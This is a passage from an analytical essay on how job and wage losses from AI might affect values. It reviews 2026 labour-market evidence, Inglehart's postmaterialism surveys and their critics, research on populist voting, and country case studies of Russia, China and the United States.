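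Part of his evidence comes from experiments. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that randomly chosen others could not get it. In another, people bid for art prints, and making a print exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it but by only 21 percent if AI had been involved. These results support the claim about art and luxuries, but a patient may not care whether a good nurse is exclusive. Restrepo doubts that a human touch protects jobs at all. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system were always available, knew the patient perfectly and had the skill of the world's best therapists.

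A commenter below Imas's essay, writing from Trammell's point of view, objects that technology also creates new things to buy. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, even though people are now hundreds of times richer. In the essay, Imas says he predicts only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share will rise. Another reader points out that his argument assumes the gains from AI reach ordinary people. If only a few owners get rich, demand for relational work depends on what they choose to buy. Imas's list overlaps with the precarious service jobs that Inglehart and Norris predicted, so the two forecasts differ mainly in how well and how reliably such jobs would pay.

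### Wages, hiring and unemployment in 2026

Wages had not collapsed by late 2026. In November, average hourly pay in the United States was 3.0 percent higher than a year earlier, before inflation, and unemployment was 4.0 percent, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Hiring was weak, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. These totals cannot isolate the effect of AI.

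*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month, up to June 2026, and found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, and the effect did not appear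 in base pay.

The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do their tasks rather than to help with them, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Both facts point towards AI as a cause. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. The researchers present the figures as an early warning, not as a measurement of what AI caused.

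The pattern also differs from what Autor and Thompson expected for junior software engineers, which was lower pay and possibly more jobs. If employers respond to AI by not hiring, average wages can look healthy while beginners struggle to find work.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs of this in the national survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. They compared June through August 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no statistically significant rise in graduate unemployment, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll findings if young people who couldn't get jobs exposed to AI took other jobs. The survey also covers few people in each group, so it could miss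 a modest effect.

French evidence resembles the payroll study's findings. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. They also find that fewer contracts have ended, and that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

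The forecasts are far more dramatic than these measurements. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Their figures show no such spike up to August. In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now. The data end in the summer of 2026, so they cannot show what effect newer systems will have.

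The people with the clearest losses so far are aged 22 to 25, which makes them an awkward test of Inglehart's theory. They have already grown up, so under the theory any change in their values should fade if they find work.

### Low wages, low income, insecurity and loss of rank

Falling wages could harm people in several ways that need not occur together. In the model, the worker whose wage has dropped from 0.70 to 0.35 has low pay, but she does not have a low income if she also receives 0.50 from the government or owns shares in the machines. Autor and Thompson prefer to give everyone such shares from birth, because government payments need continuing political support.

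Her security depends on whether she can count on the money. An income of 0.85 may feel precarious if 0.50 of it depends on the next election, and someone who still earns 0.70 may worry because software has just replaced a colleague. Restrepo shows how insecurity could spread even if average wages ended up higher. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and the only constraint is developing the programs, pay for a skill can drop suddenly once a program can do the work, and nobody knows whose skill will be next. Existential security concerns people's confidence that they can count on their income, so a survey that records only wages or income could miss a decline in it.

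People can lose rank even with a high, guaranteed income. The workers in the model used to receive 0.70 out of a total of 1. With the government's payment they receive 0.85 out of 5.01, and the owners of land and AI keep the other 4.16. The workers can buy more than before, but their share of the economy's output has fallen from most of it to about a sixth, and they may also miss the respect that came with being needed. A reader of Trammell's essay objects that people judge their lives partly by comparison with others. Someone replying to that objection guesses that much longer lives and a wealth of new goods would outweigh the envy for most people. If that guess is wrong, status anxiety could make people less tolerant even in a society where nobody is poor or at risk of becoming poor, which Inglehart's theory would not predict.

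## Repeated value surveys since 1970

If insecurity makes people more materialist, the recessions and slow income growth since the 1970s should have affected survey answers. Researchers first asked Inglehart's four-goal question in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands in February 1970, and have repeated it often enough to look for such an effect. These surveys are repeated cross-sections, which sample different people each time, so they cannot show whether any particular person's values changed.

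### Samples and scores

Most of the evidence for the first three decades comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Community's twice-yearly opinion survey, which included the question in almost every year from 1970 to 1997. Two academic programmes, the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, cover more countries at longer intervals. The European Values Study started in 1981 and has been repeated every nine years. According to the study's *About EVS*, its 2008 round of interviews covered about 70,000 people in 47 countries and regions. The World Values Survey asks many of the same questions on other continents.

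Researchers usually summarise a population's answers by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. In West Germany in 1970, 10 percent of respondents were postmaterialists and 43 percent were materialists, so the balance was −33. Some graphs instead show an average score, with 1 for a materialist, 2 for a mixed respondent and 3 for a postmaterialist. This average equals 2 plus the balance divided by 100, which gives 1.67 for West Germany in 1970.

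A longer version of the question has twelve goals in three sets of four. The added goals include economic growth, fighting crime, more say at work and a society in which ideas count. Someone worried about the economy can therefore say so without picking the goal about prices, but none of the twelve goals is about jobs. The usual score is the number of postmaterialist goals a person picks, from 0 to 5.

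The balance is the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists. Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, point out that it can rise even when postmaterialists become rarer. If postmaterialists fall from 30 to 25 percent and materialists from 20 to 10 percent, the balance rises from +10 to +15. In eight European countries between 1976 and 1992, about a quarter of the year-to-year changes in the balance were misleading in this way about one of the two groups.

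### From four to one to a narrow lead

*Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) combines the six-country series. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one. By 2006, postmaterialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, materialists went from outnumbering postmaterialists by three to one to being outnumbered by two to one. Inglehart had put the American postmaterialist lead at 2.5 to one around 2000, so it may already have been shrinking.

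In 1970, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists among Europeans aged 18 to 25. Among those 65 and over, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to one, or by 21 to one according to another passage in the same article. This ratio is unstable because so few older people were postmaterialists. If 48 percent were materialists, for example, the ratio would be 12 to one with 4 percent postmaterialists and 21 to one with 2.3 percent.

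By 2006 the movement had almost stopped. The four cohorts born between 1946 and 1985 all had a balance of about +5, and the two youngest were slightly below the two before them. Inglehart attributes this to economic security, which had not risen in Western Europe for two decades. Most of the growth in incomes had gone to the better-off, governments had cut back the welfare state, and many young people were out of work. This fits the socialization hypothesis, under which generations that grow up equally secure should have similar values. But Inglehart offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the reversal among the young was tiny.

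Tolerance kept spreading over the same years. In five of the six countries (Belgium is missing from the data), the share of people who said homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. The share who thought men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 20 percent in 2006.

The arrival of new generations cannot easily explain the change of opinion on homosexuality. In 1981, 34 percent of people aged 18 to 24 gave the intolerant answer, as did 75 percent of those over 65. People who were adults in 1981 still made up more than half of the adult population in 2006. Even if they had all been as tolerant as the youngest group and had kept their views, they would have contributed at least 17 of the 21 percentage points of intolerant answers in 2006. Hardly anyone under 43 could then have given that answer. It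 is much more likely that many adults changed their minds. Inglehart accepts that current conditions also affected these answers, but by his own account security was not rising for most of this period. Something else must have made people more tolerant and outweighed two decades of economic disappointment.

The next complete wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and the World Values Survey and the European Values Study combined their data for it. The European Values Study's *New dataset versions* counts 102 surveys in 92 countries and regions, with more than 156,000 respondents. Nearly all the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the data can serve as a baseline for measuring the effects of current AI but cannot show those effects. The World Values Survey began another wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies'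 *World Values Survey*. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports that the first country began interviewing in December 2025 and the others were to follow during 2026.

### How new generations change the average

A simple formula separates the effect of generational replacement from that of current conditions:

average in a given year = sum over cohorts of (cohort's share of adults × cohort's level) + period effect

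A cohort's level is its balance under normal conditions. The period effect is the number of points by which current conditions raise or lower every cohort's balance. The table applies the formula to the six countries. It uses rounded, illustrative levels and shares that roughly match Inglehart's ratios, and sets the period effect in 1970 at zero.

| Year of birth | Level | Share of adults in 1970 | Share of adults in 2006 |
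|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1926 | −45 | 45% | 0% |
| 1926–1945 | −20 | 40% | 25% |
| After 1945 | +1 | 15% | 75% |
| **Average without period effect** | | **−28** | **−4** |

For 1970 the weighted average is 0.45 × (−45) + 0.40 × (−20) + 0.15 × 1, or about −28. That corresponds to roughly 38 percent materialists and 10 percent postmaterialists, a ratio of about four to one. By 2006 the oldest group had almost disappeared, and the average would have risen by 24 points even if no one had changed their answers. Adding a period effect of +4 brings the average to about zero and the post-war cohorts to the +5 Inglehart found. He also reports that most cohorts were slightly more postmaterialist at the end of the series than at the start.

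The same arithmetic explains why the movement slowed. As the remaining people born before 1946 die, the average will rise by another five points. After that, replacement will change the average only if new cohorts differ from the post-war ones.

### The dip in the 1970s and the recovery

Replacement should also have raised the average during the 1970s. If the three groups made up 30, 36 and 34 percent of adults in 1980, the average without a period effect would have been about −20, eight points higher than in 1970. But Inglehart and Norris report that the whole population became more materialist between 1970 and 1980, in response to a major recession. On these figures, bad times must have pushed every cohort down by more than eight points to outweigh replacement.

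The cohorts then returned to about their earlier levels as the economy recovered. The recession had a noticeable effect, but it was much smaller than the difference between people who grew up before and after the war. The oldest and youngest groups in the table are 46 points apart. The recession also did not permanently change the values of people who were adults at the time, as the socialization hypothesis predicts.

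The dips followed inflation closely, which is unsurprising because one of the two materialist goals in the question is fighting rising prices. That wording also makes the dips hard to interpret. People may have become more anxious about survival in general, or they may only have noticed that prices were rising.

### Whether ageing could produce the same figures

The table is based on the assumption that people do not become more materialist as they age. A rival account, in which generations do not differ at all, fits most of the same numbers. Suppose each year of age lowers a person's score by 0.75 points and each calendar year raises everyone's score by 0.75. Between 1970 and 2006, a person would lose 27 points from ageing and gain 27 from the changing times, so every cohort would look stable. A 20-year-old would always score 45 points higher than an 80-year-old. The average would rise by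 27 points if the mix of ages stayed the same.

More surveys of the same kind would not separate the effects of age, survey year and year of birth, because any two of these determine the third. Researchers have to add an assumption. Inglehart assumes that good and bad years cancel out in the long run, so that no steady trend over time shifts everyone's values, and a cohort whose values look stable really is stable.

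The post-war cohorts provide some support for him. Under the rival account, people born in 1980 should have scored more than 20 points higher in 2006 than people born in 1950, but the two groups scored almost the same. The rival account could still hold if people born in 1980 had a less secure childhood, which happened to cancel the advantage of being young. But this explanation brings back the differences between generations that the account was meant to avoid.

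### Rising prices or lost jobs

Clarke and colleagues make a more damaging criticism. In the early 1980s, inflation fell sharply in Western Europe while unemployment rose. People who used to worry about prices now worried about jobs, but the four-goal question had no option for jobs. Someone who feared unemployment and no longer cared about inflation would not choose prices, so they could only count as mixed or postmaterialist. In the eight countries, rising unemployment went together with more postmaterialists, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

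Clarke and colleagues tested their explanation with an experiment in Canada in February 1996, when inflation was 1.6 percent and unemployment 9.7 percent. They mailed a questionnaire to people who had taken part in earlier national surveys, and 65 percent replied. A random half received the standard question. The other half received a version in which "creating more jobs" replaced "fighting rising prices". In the first group, 15 percent chose fighting rising prices as their most important goal, while 52 percent of the second group chose creating more jobs. The researchers ran similar experiments in Germany in 1996 and 1997.

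| Survey | Materialists, prices version | Materialists, jobs version | Balance, prices version | Balance, jobs version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | 25% | 38% | −8 | −27 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | 30% | 42% | −14 | −35 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 26% | 43% | −9 | −37 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | 35% | 53% | −24 | −51 |

In 1997 the German respondents answered both versions, about 15 minutes apart. Of the western Germans who counted as postmaterialists on the prices version, 69 percent counted as mixed or materialist on the jobs version. Their basic values can hardly have changed in that time.

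The Canadian results suggest that the jobs version did not produce more materialists merely because jobs are a more popular goal than stable prices. Among people more worried about unemployment than about inflation, the balance was −2 on the prices version and −37 on the jobs version. Among those equally worried about both, the jobs version produced fewer materialists, 26 percent compared with 34 percent on the prices version. The difference in wording mainly affected people whose chief economic worry was missing from the standard list.

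Inglehart and Abramson (1999) answered this criticism in *Measuring Postmaterialism*. They agreed that inflation affects survey answers but still found a substantial shift towards postmaterialism after allowing for it. In an earlier exchange, Abramson, Inglehart and a colleague had argued that the strange link between unemployment and postmaterialism disappears once the analysis includes a steady upward trend, which they took to represent younger generations replacing older ones. Clarke and colleagues replied that the trend might equally represent falling inflation and rising unemployment, because all three moved together.

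The experiments do not show how large the real shift was, because nobody asked the jobs version in 1970. West Germany's balance was about −34 on the prices version in its first survey and −35 on the jobs version in 1996. If the prices version captured people's economic worries well in 1970, when jobs were plentiful, West Germans had barely changed in 26 years. If many people would have chosen jobs even then, the true starting point was lower and values did shift somewhat. The persistent gap between young and old within the same survey is harder to attribute to inflation, since both faced the same prices. The differences between generations are therefore better established than the size of the overall shift.

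Because of this flaw, a programmer who once worried about prices and now fears that software will take her job may register as having become less materialist. The opposite error is possible in surveys from 2021 and 2022, when inflation rose steeply in rich countries while unemployment fell or stayed low. People who felt secure in their jobs may have registered as more materialist.

### Whether the goals belong on one scale

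The index also assumes that people who want order tend to want stable prices too, and that people who value free speech also want more say in government. Two political scientists, Davis and Davenport, argued that respondents' first and second choices are randomly related. Inglehart and Abramson replied that this criticism rests on unwarranted assumptions about forced choices. After someone chooses order, one materialist goal and two postmaterialist ones remain, so a random second choice would be materialist only one time in three. They added that the index predicts people's views on other issues well, but it might do so even if only one or two of the goals were related to those views.

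The evidence from other parts of the world is worse for the index. *Postmaterialism in world societies* examined the three sets of four goals in 42 societies from the 1990–93 World Values Survey. People's scores on one set were almost unrelated to their scores on the others, and in three-quarters of the countries the sets failed minimum statistical standards for measuring a single dimension. The results for single goals made more sense, because the priority people gave to order or to stable prices matched conditions in their society. Rabušic (2000) found in *Is Czech Society 'Post-materialist'?* that the twelve-goal version also failed in Czechoslovakia, so he used the four-goal version to follow Czech values through the 1990s.

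Inglehart disagrees, arguing that factor analysis finds a clear materialist and postmaterialist dimension in almost every society tested. He accepts that a different form of the analysis splits the materialist goals into economic and physical security, and he considers both methods legitimate. The choice matters if wages fall, because a person who loses income may put the economy first without wanting more policing or a stronger leader. An index that combines the two kinds of security cannot show whether one leads to the other.

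A country's average can be informative even when a single person's score is mostly noise, because if many of a thousand respondents answer carelessly, their errors largely cancel out. Averaging does not help if a question means different things in different places. "Maintaining order" may bring to mind street crime in one country and civil war in another. This is a serious problem when comparing countries such as Sweden, where postmaterialists outnumber materialists by five to one, and Pakistan, where materialists lead by 55 to one. It matters less for a series that repeats the same question in the same language for decades, although Clarke's experiments show that the meaning of an answer can also change over time.

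### From values to votes

In the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden, 70 percent of pure materialists wanted employers to prefer their own nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce, compared with 25 percent of pure postmaterialists. Inglehart and Norris think that such attitudes determine who votes for populist authoritarian parties, and that declining security explains why these parties have grown.

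The first claim relies on the European Social Survey, which questions a new sample every two years. In an analysis of 32 countries, all five cultural measures predicted support for these parties, but employment status was the only one of five economic measures that did. Support was strongest among small proprietors, not poorly paid manual workers. In the 2016 American election, voters most concerned about the economy favoured Clinton, and those most concerned about immigration favoured Trump.

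The two claims are compatible. Suppose half of a country's voters hold traditional views, and 20 percent of them vote for a populist party, compared with 4 percent of other voters. The party gets 12 percent of the vote. If a period of insecurity doubles both rates, it gets 24 percent. Traditional voters are five times as likely as others to support the party both before and after, but insecurity accounts for all of its growth. This can happen even if people who lost their jobs are no more likely than their neighbours to support the party, because a worsening economy can worry everyone.

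However, anything else that changed over the same decades could also have caused the growth. Inglehart and Norris themselves mention high immigration, and they call their conclusions tentative because they have no series on populist voting to match the one on values. Their main example is the Danish People's Party, whose share of the vote in European Parliament elections rose from 7 percent in 2004 to 27 percent in 2014, with the Great Recession in between. Voters often punish the established parties in these elections. In the national election of 2011, soon after the recession, the party received about 12 percent, slightly less than in 2007. If the recession caused the party's rise, it took some years to have an effect.

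In *Cultural Backlash*, Norris and Inglehart (2019) turn the cultural half of the argument into a theory about generations. They argue that as liberal values spread, older conservatives go from a majority to a minority, feel like strangers in their own country and turn to parties that promise to restore the old order. If this is right, support for those parties should decline as the older generations die.

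Schäfer (2021), in *Cultural Backlash?*, found little support for the theory in the same evidence. He first objects that the generations hardly disagree. On Norris and Inglehart's 0-to-100 scale of authoritarian values, the generation born before 1946 scores 69.3 and Millennials score 62.9. Norris and Inglehart's graphs show one group above zero and the other below because they measured each score from the overall average, which would split any two groups that differ at all. On the original scale, every generation agrees on average that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Schäfer also doubts that the scale measures authoritarianism, since many of its questions, which come from Schwartz's list of values, are about wanting to be safe.

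Schäfer's second objection is that Norris and Inglehart analysed votes for authoritarian parties and populist parties separately, although their theory is about parties that are both. Using a later round of the European Social Survey with 22,470 voters, he found almost no difference between generations in support for parties that combine the two. After he allowed for characteristics such as education, each younger generation was more likely to vote for them than the one before. Neither result gives any reason to expect these parties to lose support as older voters die. The first is the better guide to that change, because the second compares young and old people who are otherwise alike, while real generations also differ in education.

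Schäfer accepts cultural explanations in part. In his analysis, opposition to immigration and distrust of politicians strongly predict a vote for these parties, but general authoritarian values have no significant effect once he controls for such attitudes. If authoritarian values make people oppose immigration, his method would hide part of those values' influence. Still, he observes that supporters of the radical right do not seem to hold a complete authoritarian worldview, since many oppose immigration without objecting to gay marriage or women's equality. Inglehart and Norris's authoritarian reflex, which combines submission to leaders, conformity and hostility to outsiders, may therefore be several separate reactions, and insecurity could set off one without the others.

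*The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025) also finds a limited role for generations. Conflict between their values helps to explain populist support only in specific cases. Status anxiety also helps to explain it, but less than some other cultural concerns. This finding is relevant to an AI economy, where people may keep their income but lose status when software takes over skilled work.

All these comparisons treat economic and cultural motives as competing explanations, which could make the economic ones look weaker than they are. Suppose a factory worker begins to resent immigrants because he fears for his job. An analysis that includes both his job insecurity and his view of immigration will attribute his vote mostly to the second, because it influences the vote more directly. Democracy Digest's *Cultural ‘retro backlash’ driving authoritarian populism* quotes Norris and Inglehart acknowledging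 that the choice between the two explanations may "be somewhat artificial", since economic insecurity may itself provoke the cultural reaction. Surveying each person only once cannot establish whether the worker's fear or his resentment came first.

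## Comparing countries over time to see whether security comes first

Richer countries tend to have a larger share of postmaterialists. In his 2016 reply to Brym, Inglehart put the correlation between income per head and that share at 0.65, using countries that contain over 90 percent of the world's population. He matched incomes in 1995 with each country's latest value survey because he expected values to follow the economy after a long delay. Squaring the correlation shows that income statistically accounts for about 42 percent of the variation between countries.

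This correlation does not show that falling incomes would reverse anyone's values. A Protestant history might have made some countries both rich and tolerant, in which case halving their incomes would not make them less tolerant. Or tolerance might come first and make a country rich, for instance because women and minorities can take the jobs they do best. Either would produce the same correlation. Following countries over time helps to separate these possibilities, because a cause has to come before its effect.

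### Brym and Inglehart on Russia, China and the United States

In the essay that provoked Inglehart's reply, Brym (2016) tracked answers to the four-goal question in three large countries between 1989 and 2014.

| Country | Change in the share of postmaterialists | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Down more than 8 points | 17% |
| China | Down more than 10 points | 3% |
| Russia | Down less than 1 point | About 2% |

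Postmaterialism fell most in the United States in 1999–2005 and in China in 1990–1995, when their economies were growing. Russians did not become noticeably more postmaterialist during the oil boom of 2006 to 2012. Brym suggested that rising inequality and rivalry between the great powers could outweigh the effect of growth. Rising inequality leaves ordinary people feeling disadvantaged and ready to blame immigrants or foreign countries, and great-power rivalry gives leaders a reason to encourage nationalism.

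Brym exaggerated Russia's growth. He wrote that income per head rose by 999 percent between 1999 and 2013, and by 103 percent in real terms during the oil boom. In the inflation-adjusted World Bank series that Inglehart used, the increases were 98 percent and 19 percent. Brym's figures are probably in current dollars, which inflation and a stronger rouble push up. Still, real incomes almost doubled between 1999 and 2013, but hardly any Russians became postmaterialists.

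The Chinese decline may partly reflect inflation and changes in the samples rather than a change in values. Consumer prices in China rose by about 3 percent in 1990 and 17 percent in 1995, and one of the two materialist answers is fighting rising prices. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018), in *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, note that early waves of the World Values Survey included too few rural and illiterate people. If the 1990 sample contained too many educated city dwellers, it probably overstated how postmaterialist China was.

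Inglehart's main reply on China was that security depends much more on how well people live than on how fast their incomes are growing. At least 30 million Chinese had starved within living memory, after the Great Leap Forward, and hundreds of millions were still poor. He had said in a 2012 lecture that China would begin to approach Sweden "in the long run", which sets no date by which the prediction could be judged wrong.

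Inglehart and Brym hardly disagreed about the United States. Inglehart accepted that postmaterialism had declined there, that almost all the gains from growth had gone to the richest 1 percent, and that Americans felt less secure in the world. He counted inequality and international tension as forms of insecurity, whereas Brym treated them as causes that the theory had neglected. The American case resembles the AI forecast more closely than the other two do, because output grew while most people gained little. But the period of steepest decline in American postmaterialism included the attacks of 11 September 2001, and data from one country cannot separate the effect of fear of terrorism from that of stagnant pay.

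Brym's own evidence from China does not fit his explanation well. He analysed a 2006 survey of 10,151 people in 28 provinces and similar regions, using three questions about foreign culture, democracy and obedience to the government. Contrary to Inglehart's theory, neither household income nor provincial wealth predicted the answers. But people in more unequal provinces gave more liberal answers, although Brym argued that inequality makes people nationalistic. Inglehart dismissed the analysis because the three questions might measure passing attitudes instead of basic values.

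In a later article on China, Zhang and Brym argue that growing inequality can make people of low status more liberal, because they see it as a threat, while those who gain most may prefer traditional values. This would make sense in a country where an authoritarian government is responsible for the economy, since people who feel cheated have a reason to question authority. If people reacted this way to losing work to AI, insecurity could make them less deferential, the opposite of Inglehart and Norris's authoritarian reflex. Scholars still disagree about how development has affected political attitudes in China. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is a silent revolution in the making in China*, cite some who find that it has increased support for democracy and others who find that it has strengthened support for the regime, especially in the middle class.

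### Russia's long fall in living standards

Russia is the closest case in these comparisons to a long fall in living standards. The figures below are Inglehart's, in 2005 dollars.

| Year | Real income per head | Relative to 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $5,883 | 100 |
| 1998 | $3,282 | 56 |
| 2006 | $5,776 | 98 |
| 2007 | $6,280 | 107 |
| 2013 | $6,922 | 118 |
| 2015 | $6,487 | 110 |

Average income in Russia fell by 44 percent in nine years, almost as much as the wage falls in the simple model of AI labour above, and did not recover until 2007. Russian values moved roughly as the theory predicts. According to Inglehart, Russians became more traditional and slightly more concerned with survival, and Brym agrees that postmaterialism fell fastest just after communism collapsed. The fall in postmaterialism was small in absolute terms because few Russians were postmaterialists to begin with.

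This is weak evidence about wages, because the Soviet state collapsed at the same time, which made Russians less secure in many ways besides income. An AI economy might cut most people's pay while output rose and the state kept working, so the Russian experience may overstate the effect of lower pay alone.

Some of the hostility that appeared in the crisis also lasted longer than the scarcity hypothesis predicts. When the rouble collapsed in 1998, a hard-line Communist member of parliament blamed the Jews. Polls then recorded a jump in antisemitism, which declined only modestly over the next nine years even though the economy improved greatly. By the end of that period, 40 to 50 percent of Russians agreed that Jews had too much power, although the Jewish population had fallen by 45 percent since the early 1990s and nearly half of those who remained were pensioners. A crisis may therefore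 help politicians spread hostility that adults keep after their incomes recover. If so, people might remain less tolerant after an AI shock even if their livelihoods were restored.

Brym also cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of Russians who wanted to exclude non-Russian minorities rose from 26 percent in 1991 to 53 percent in 2012. Both the collapse and the recovery happened between the two polls, so the polls do not show in which period opinion changed.

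### What could refute the theory

The theory can accommodate almost any national average because it predicts both quick dips and decades of delay. It has less room to accommodate differences between age groups within a country. Russians born in 1989 spent their whole childhood in a country poorer than the one they were born into, because income per head did not recover until 2007, when they turned 18. Russians born in the 1960s grew up with guaranteed jobs. Under the socialization hypothesis, the younger group should be unusually materialist and stay that way even after decades of prosperity. To allow for the effects of aging, the fairest test would compare the gap in materialism between these two groups with the gap between people of the same ages in a country that had no collapse. If the Russian gap were no different, the socialization hypothesis would have failed in the kind of case that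 should suit it best. Brym's figures combine all ages and stop when the younger group was about 25, so they cannot be used for this test.

Another way to test a theory is to publish predictions before the data arrive. Inglehart and Welzel did this in *Exploring the Unknown*, which predicted where every country likely to take part in the 2005–2006 survey wave would fall on the two main dimensions of values. Accurate predictions would show that the theory can place countries relative to each other, but not that a country's values change when its income does, since its history could keep it in the predicted place.

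Inglehart's reply on China also raises a problem for his forecast about AI. If values depend on the level of security, and change once a society passes a threshold at which children take survival for granted, incomes in rich countries could fall a long way before values changed back. American income per head in 2015 was about seven times Russia's, and a 44 percent fall would still have left it about four times as high. The forecast therefore requires people to lose their sense of security while they are still rich by historical standards. Inglehart believed this was possible because values depend on how secure people feel, but if so, national income is a poor guide to when values should change.

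### Reconstructing a century of values

Value surveys cover only a few decades, which is too short to see whether security or tolerance came first in most countries. Ruck and colleagues tried to extend the record back to 1900. They combined the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 1990 to 2014, covering 109 countries, and grouped respondents by decade of birth, so that people born in the 1930s, for example, represented the 1930s. They then averaged each group's answers across the survey waves, which gave up to ten data points per country, one for each decade of the century.

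The researchers concentrated on two measures. Secular values cover how little religion matters in a person's life, and tolerance covers acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide. Ruck and colleagues then fitted equations of this form, with further terms for each country and its language family:

values = a × values 20 years earlier + b × income 20 years earlier

income = c × income 20 years earlier + d × values 20 years earlier

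If prosperity makes people secular, b should be positive. If secular values come before prosperity, d should be positive.

| Outcome | Effect of its own earlier level | Effect of the other variable |
|---|---|---|
| Secular values | a = 0.97 | b = −0.02 (standard error 0.03) |
| Income | c = 0.87 | d = 0.28 (standard error 0.03) |

Earlier income did not help predict secular values. But a country that was one standard deviation more secular than its past income would suggest was about $2,800 per head richer 20 years later, in 1990 dollars. When Ruck and colleagues added tolerance to the equation for income, the effect of secular values almost disappeared, while one standard deviation of tolerance predicted an extra $3,200. They suggest that tolerance helped economies grow by bringing more people into work, especially women.

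This appears to contradict Inglehart. If prosperity did not create these values, there is less reason to expect poverty to destroy them. But the 2018 paper tests whether income comes before secular values. It does not report the same test for tolerance, which is closer to what Inglehart was trying to explain.

*Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (Ruck, Bentley and Lawson, 2020) filled this gap. It reduced the survey answers to two dimensions, secular-rationality and cosmopolitanism. Cosmopolitanism mainly measures willingness to live next door to foreigners, gay people and other outsiders. Secular-rationality came before growth and secondary schooling, and cosmopolitanism came before democracy. Neither income nor democracy predicted either set of values. Life expectancy may measure the security of survival better than income does, but it did not predict the values either,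 though it did predict later schooling and democracy. However, the study counted only effects above a minimum size, so it could have missed a weak influence of security on values.

### Why the method favours fixed values

The reconstruction works only if people keep the values they formed when young, or if later changes affect all age groups equally. In *Cultural Foundations of Modern Democracies*, Ruck, the lead author, describes starting from the assumption that people acquire their cultural values in their formative years. The method therefore assumes something close to the socialization hypothesis and cannot test it. It also cannot detect the rapid adjustment that the scarcity hypothesis predicts, because a recession that made everyone equally less tolerant for five years would leave the differences between birth decades unchanged.

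The assumption could also put events in the wrong order. Suppose two countries are equally poor and intolerant in 1930. One grows rich in the 1960s, and its adults of all ages then become tolerant. In a 1995 survey, its people born in the 1930s are more tolerant than people of the same age in the other country, so a researcher using this method would conclude that the first country was already more tolerant in the 1930s. Tolerance would seem to have come three decades before growth, although growth caused it. The terms for each country may remove some of this error, but the problem is real, because many Western adults did change their minds about homosexuality after 1981.

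In about 90 percent of the countries they tested, Ruck and colleagues found no sign that the gaps between birth decades changed from one survey to the next. This supports their assumption for the years after 1990 but is weak evidence about the 1960s. In the later paper, they simulated slow changes affecting all age groups and found that birth decades could still stand in for past periods. They also point out that in some countries secular values declined shortly before income did. My imaginary example could not easily produce such a reversal, so these declines are better evidence for their conclusion than the general upward trends.

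The comparison also fits Inglehart's theory imperfectly. The theory concerns conditions while a cohort was growing up, but the main analysis relates a cohort's values to income 10 to 30 years before its decade of birth. When the researchers instead dated each cohort to its teens or twenties, which brings part of childhood into the comparison, the order of events stayed the same. Secular values are also almost entirely predictable from their own past. The equation explains 99 percent of their variation, which leaves little for income to explain.

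Most importantly for the AI forecast, the analysis largely excludes the former Soviet states because they lack credible income figures from before 1990. The remaining countries mostly grew richer over the century, and averaging by decade obscures their recessions. The results therefore seriously challenge the claim that prosperity made people secular and tolerant, but they are much less informative about the effects of a long fall in income.

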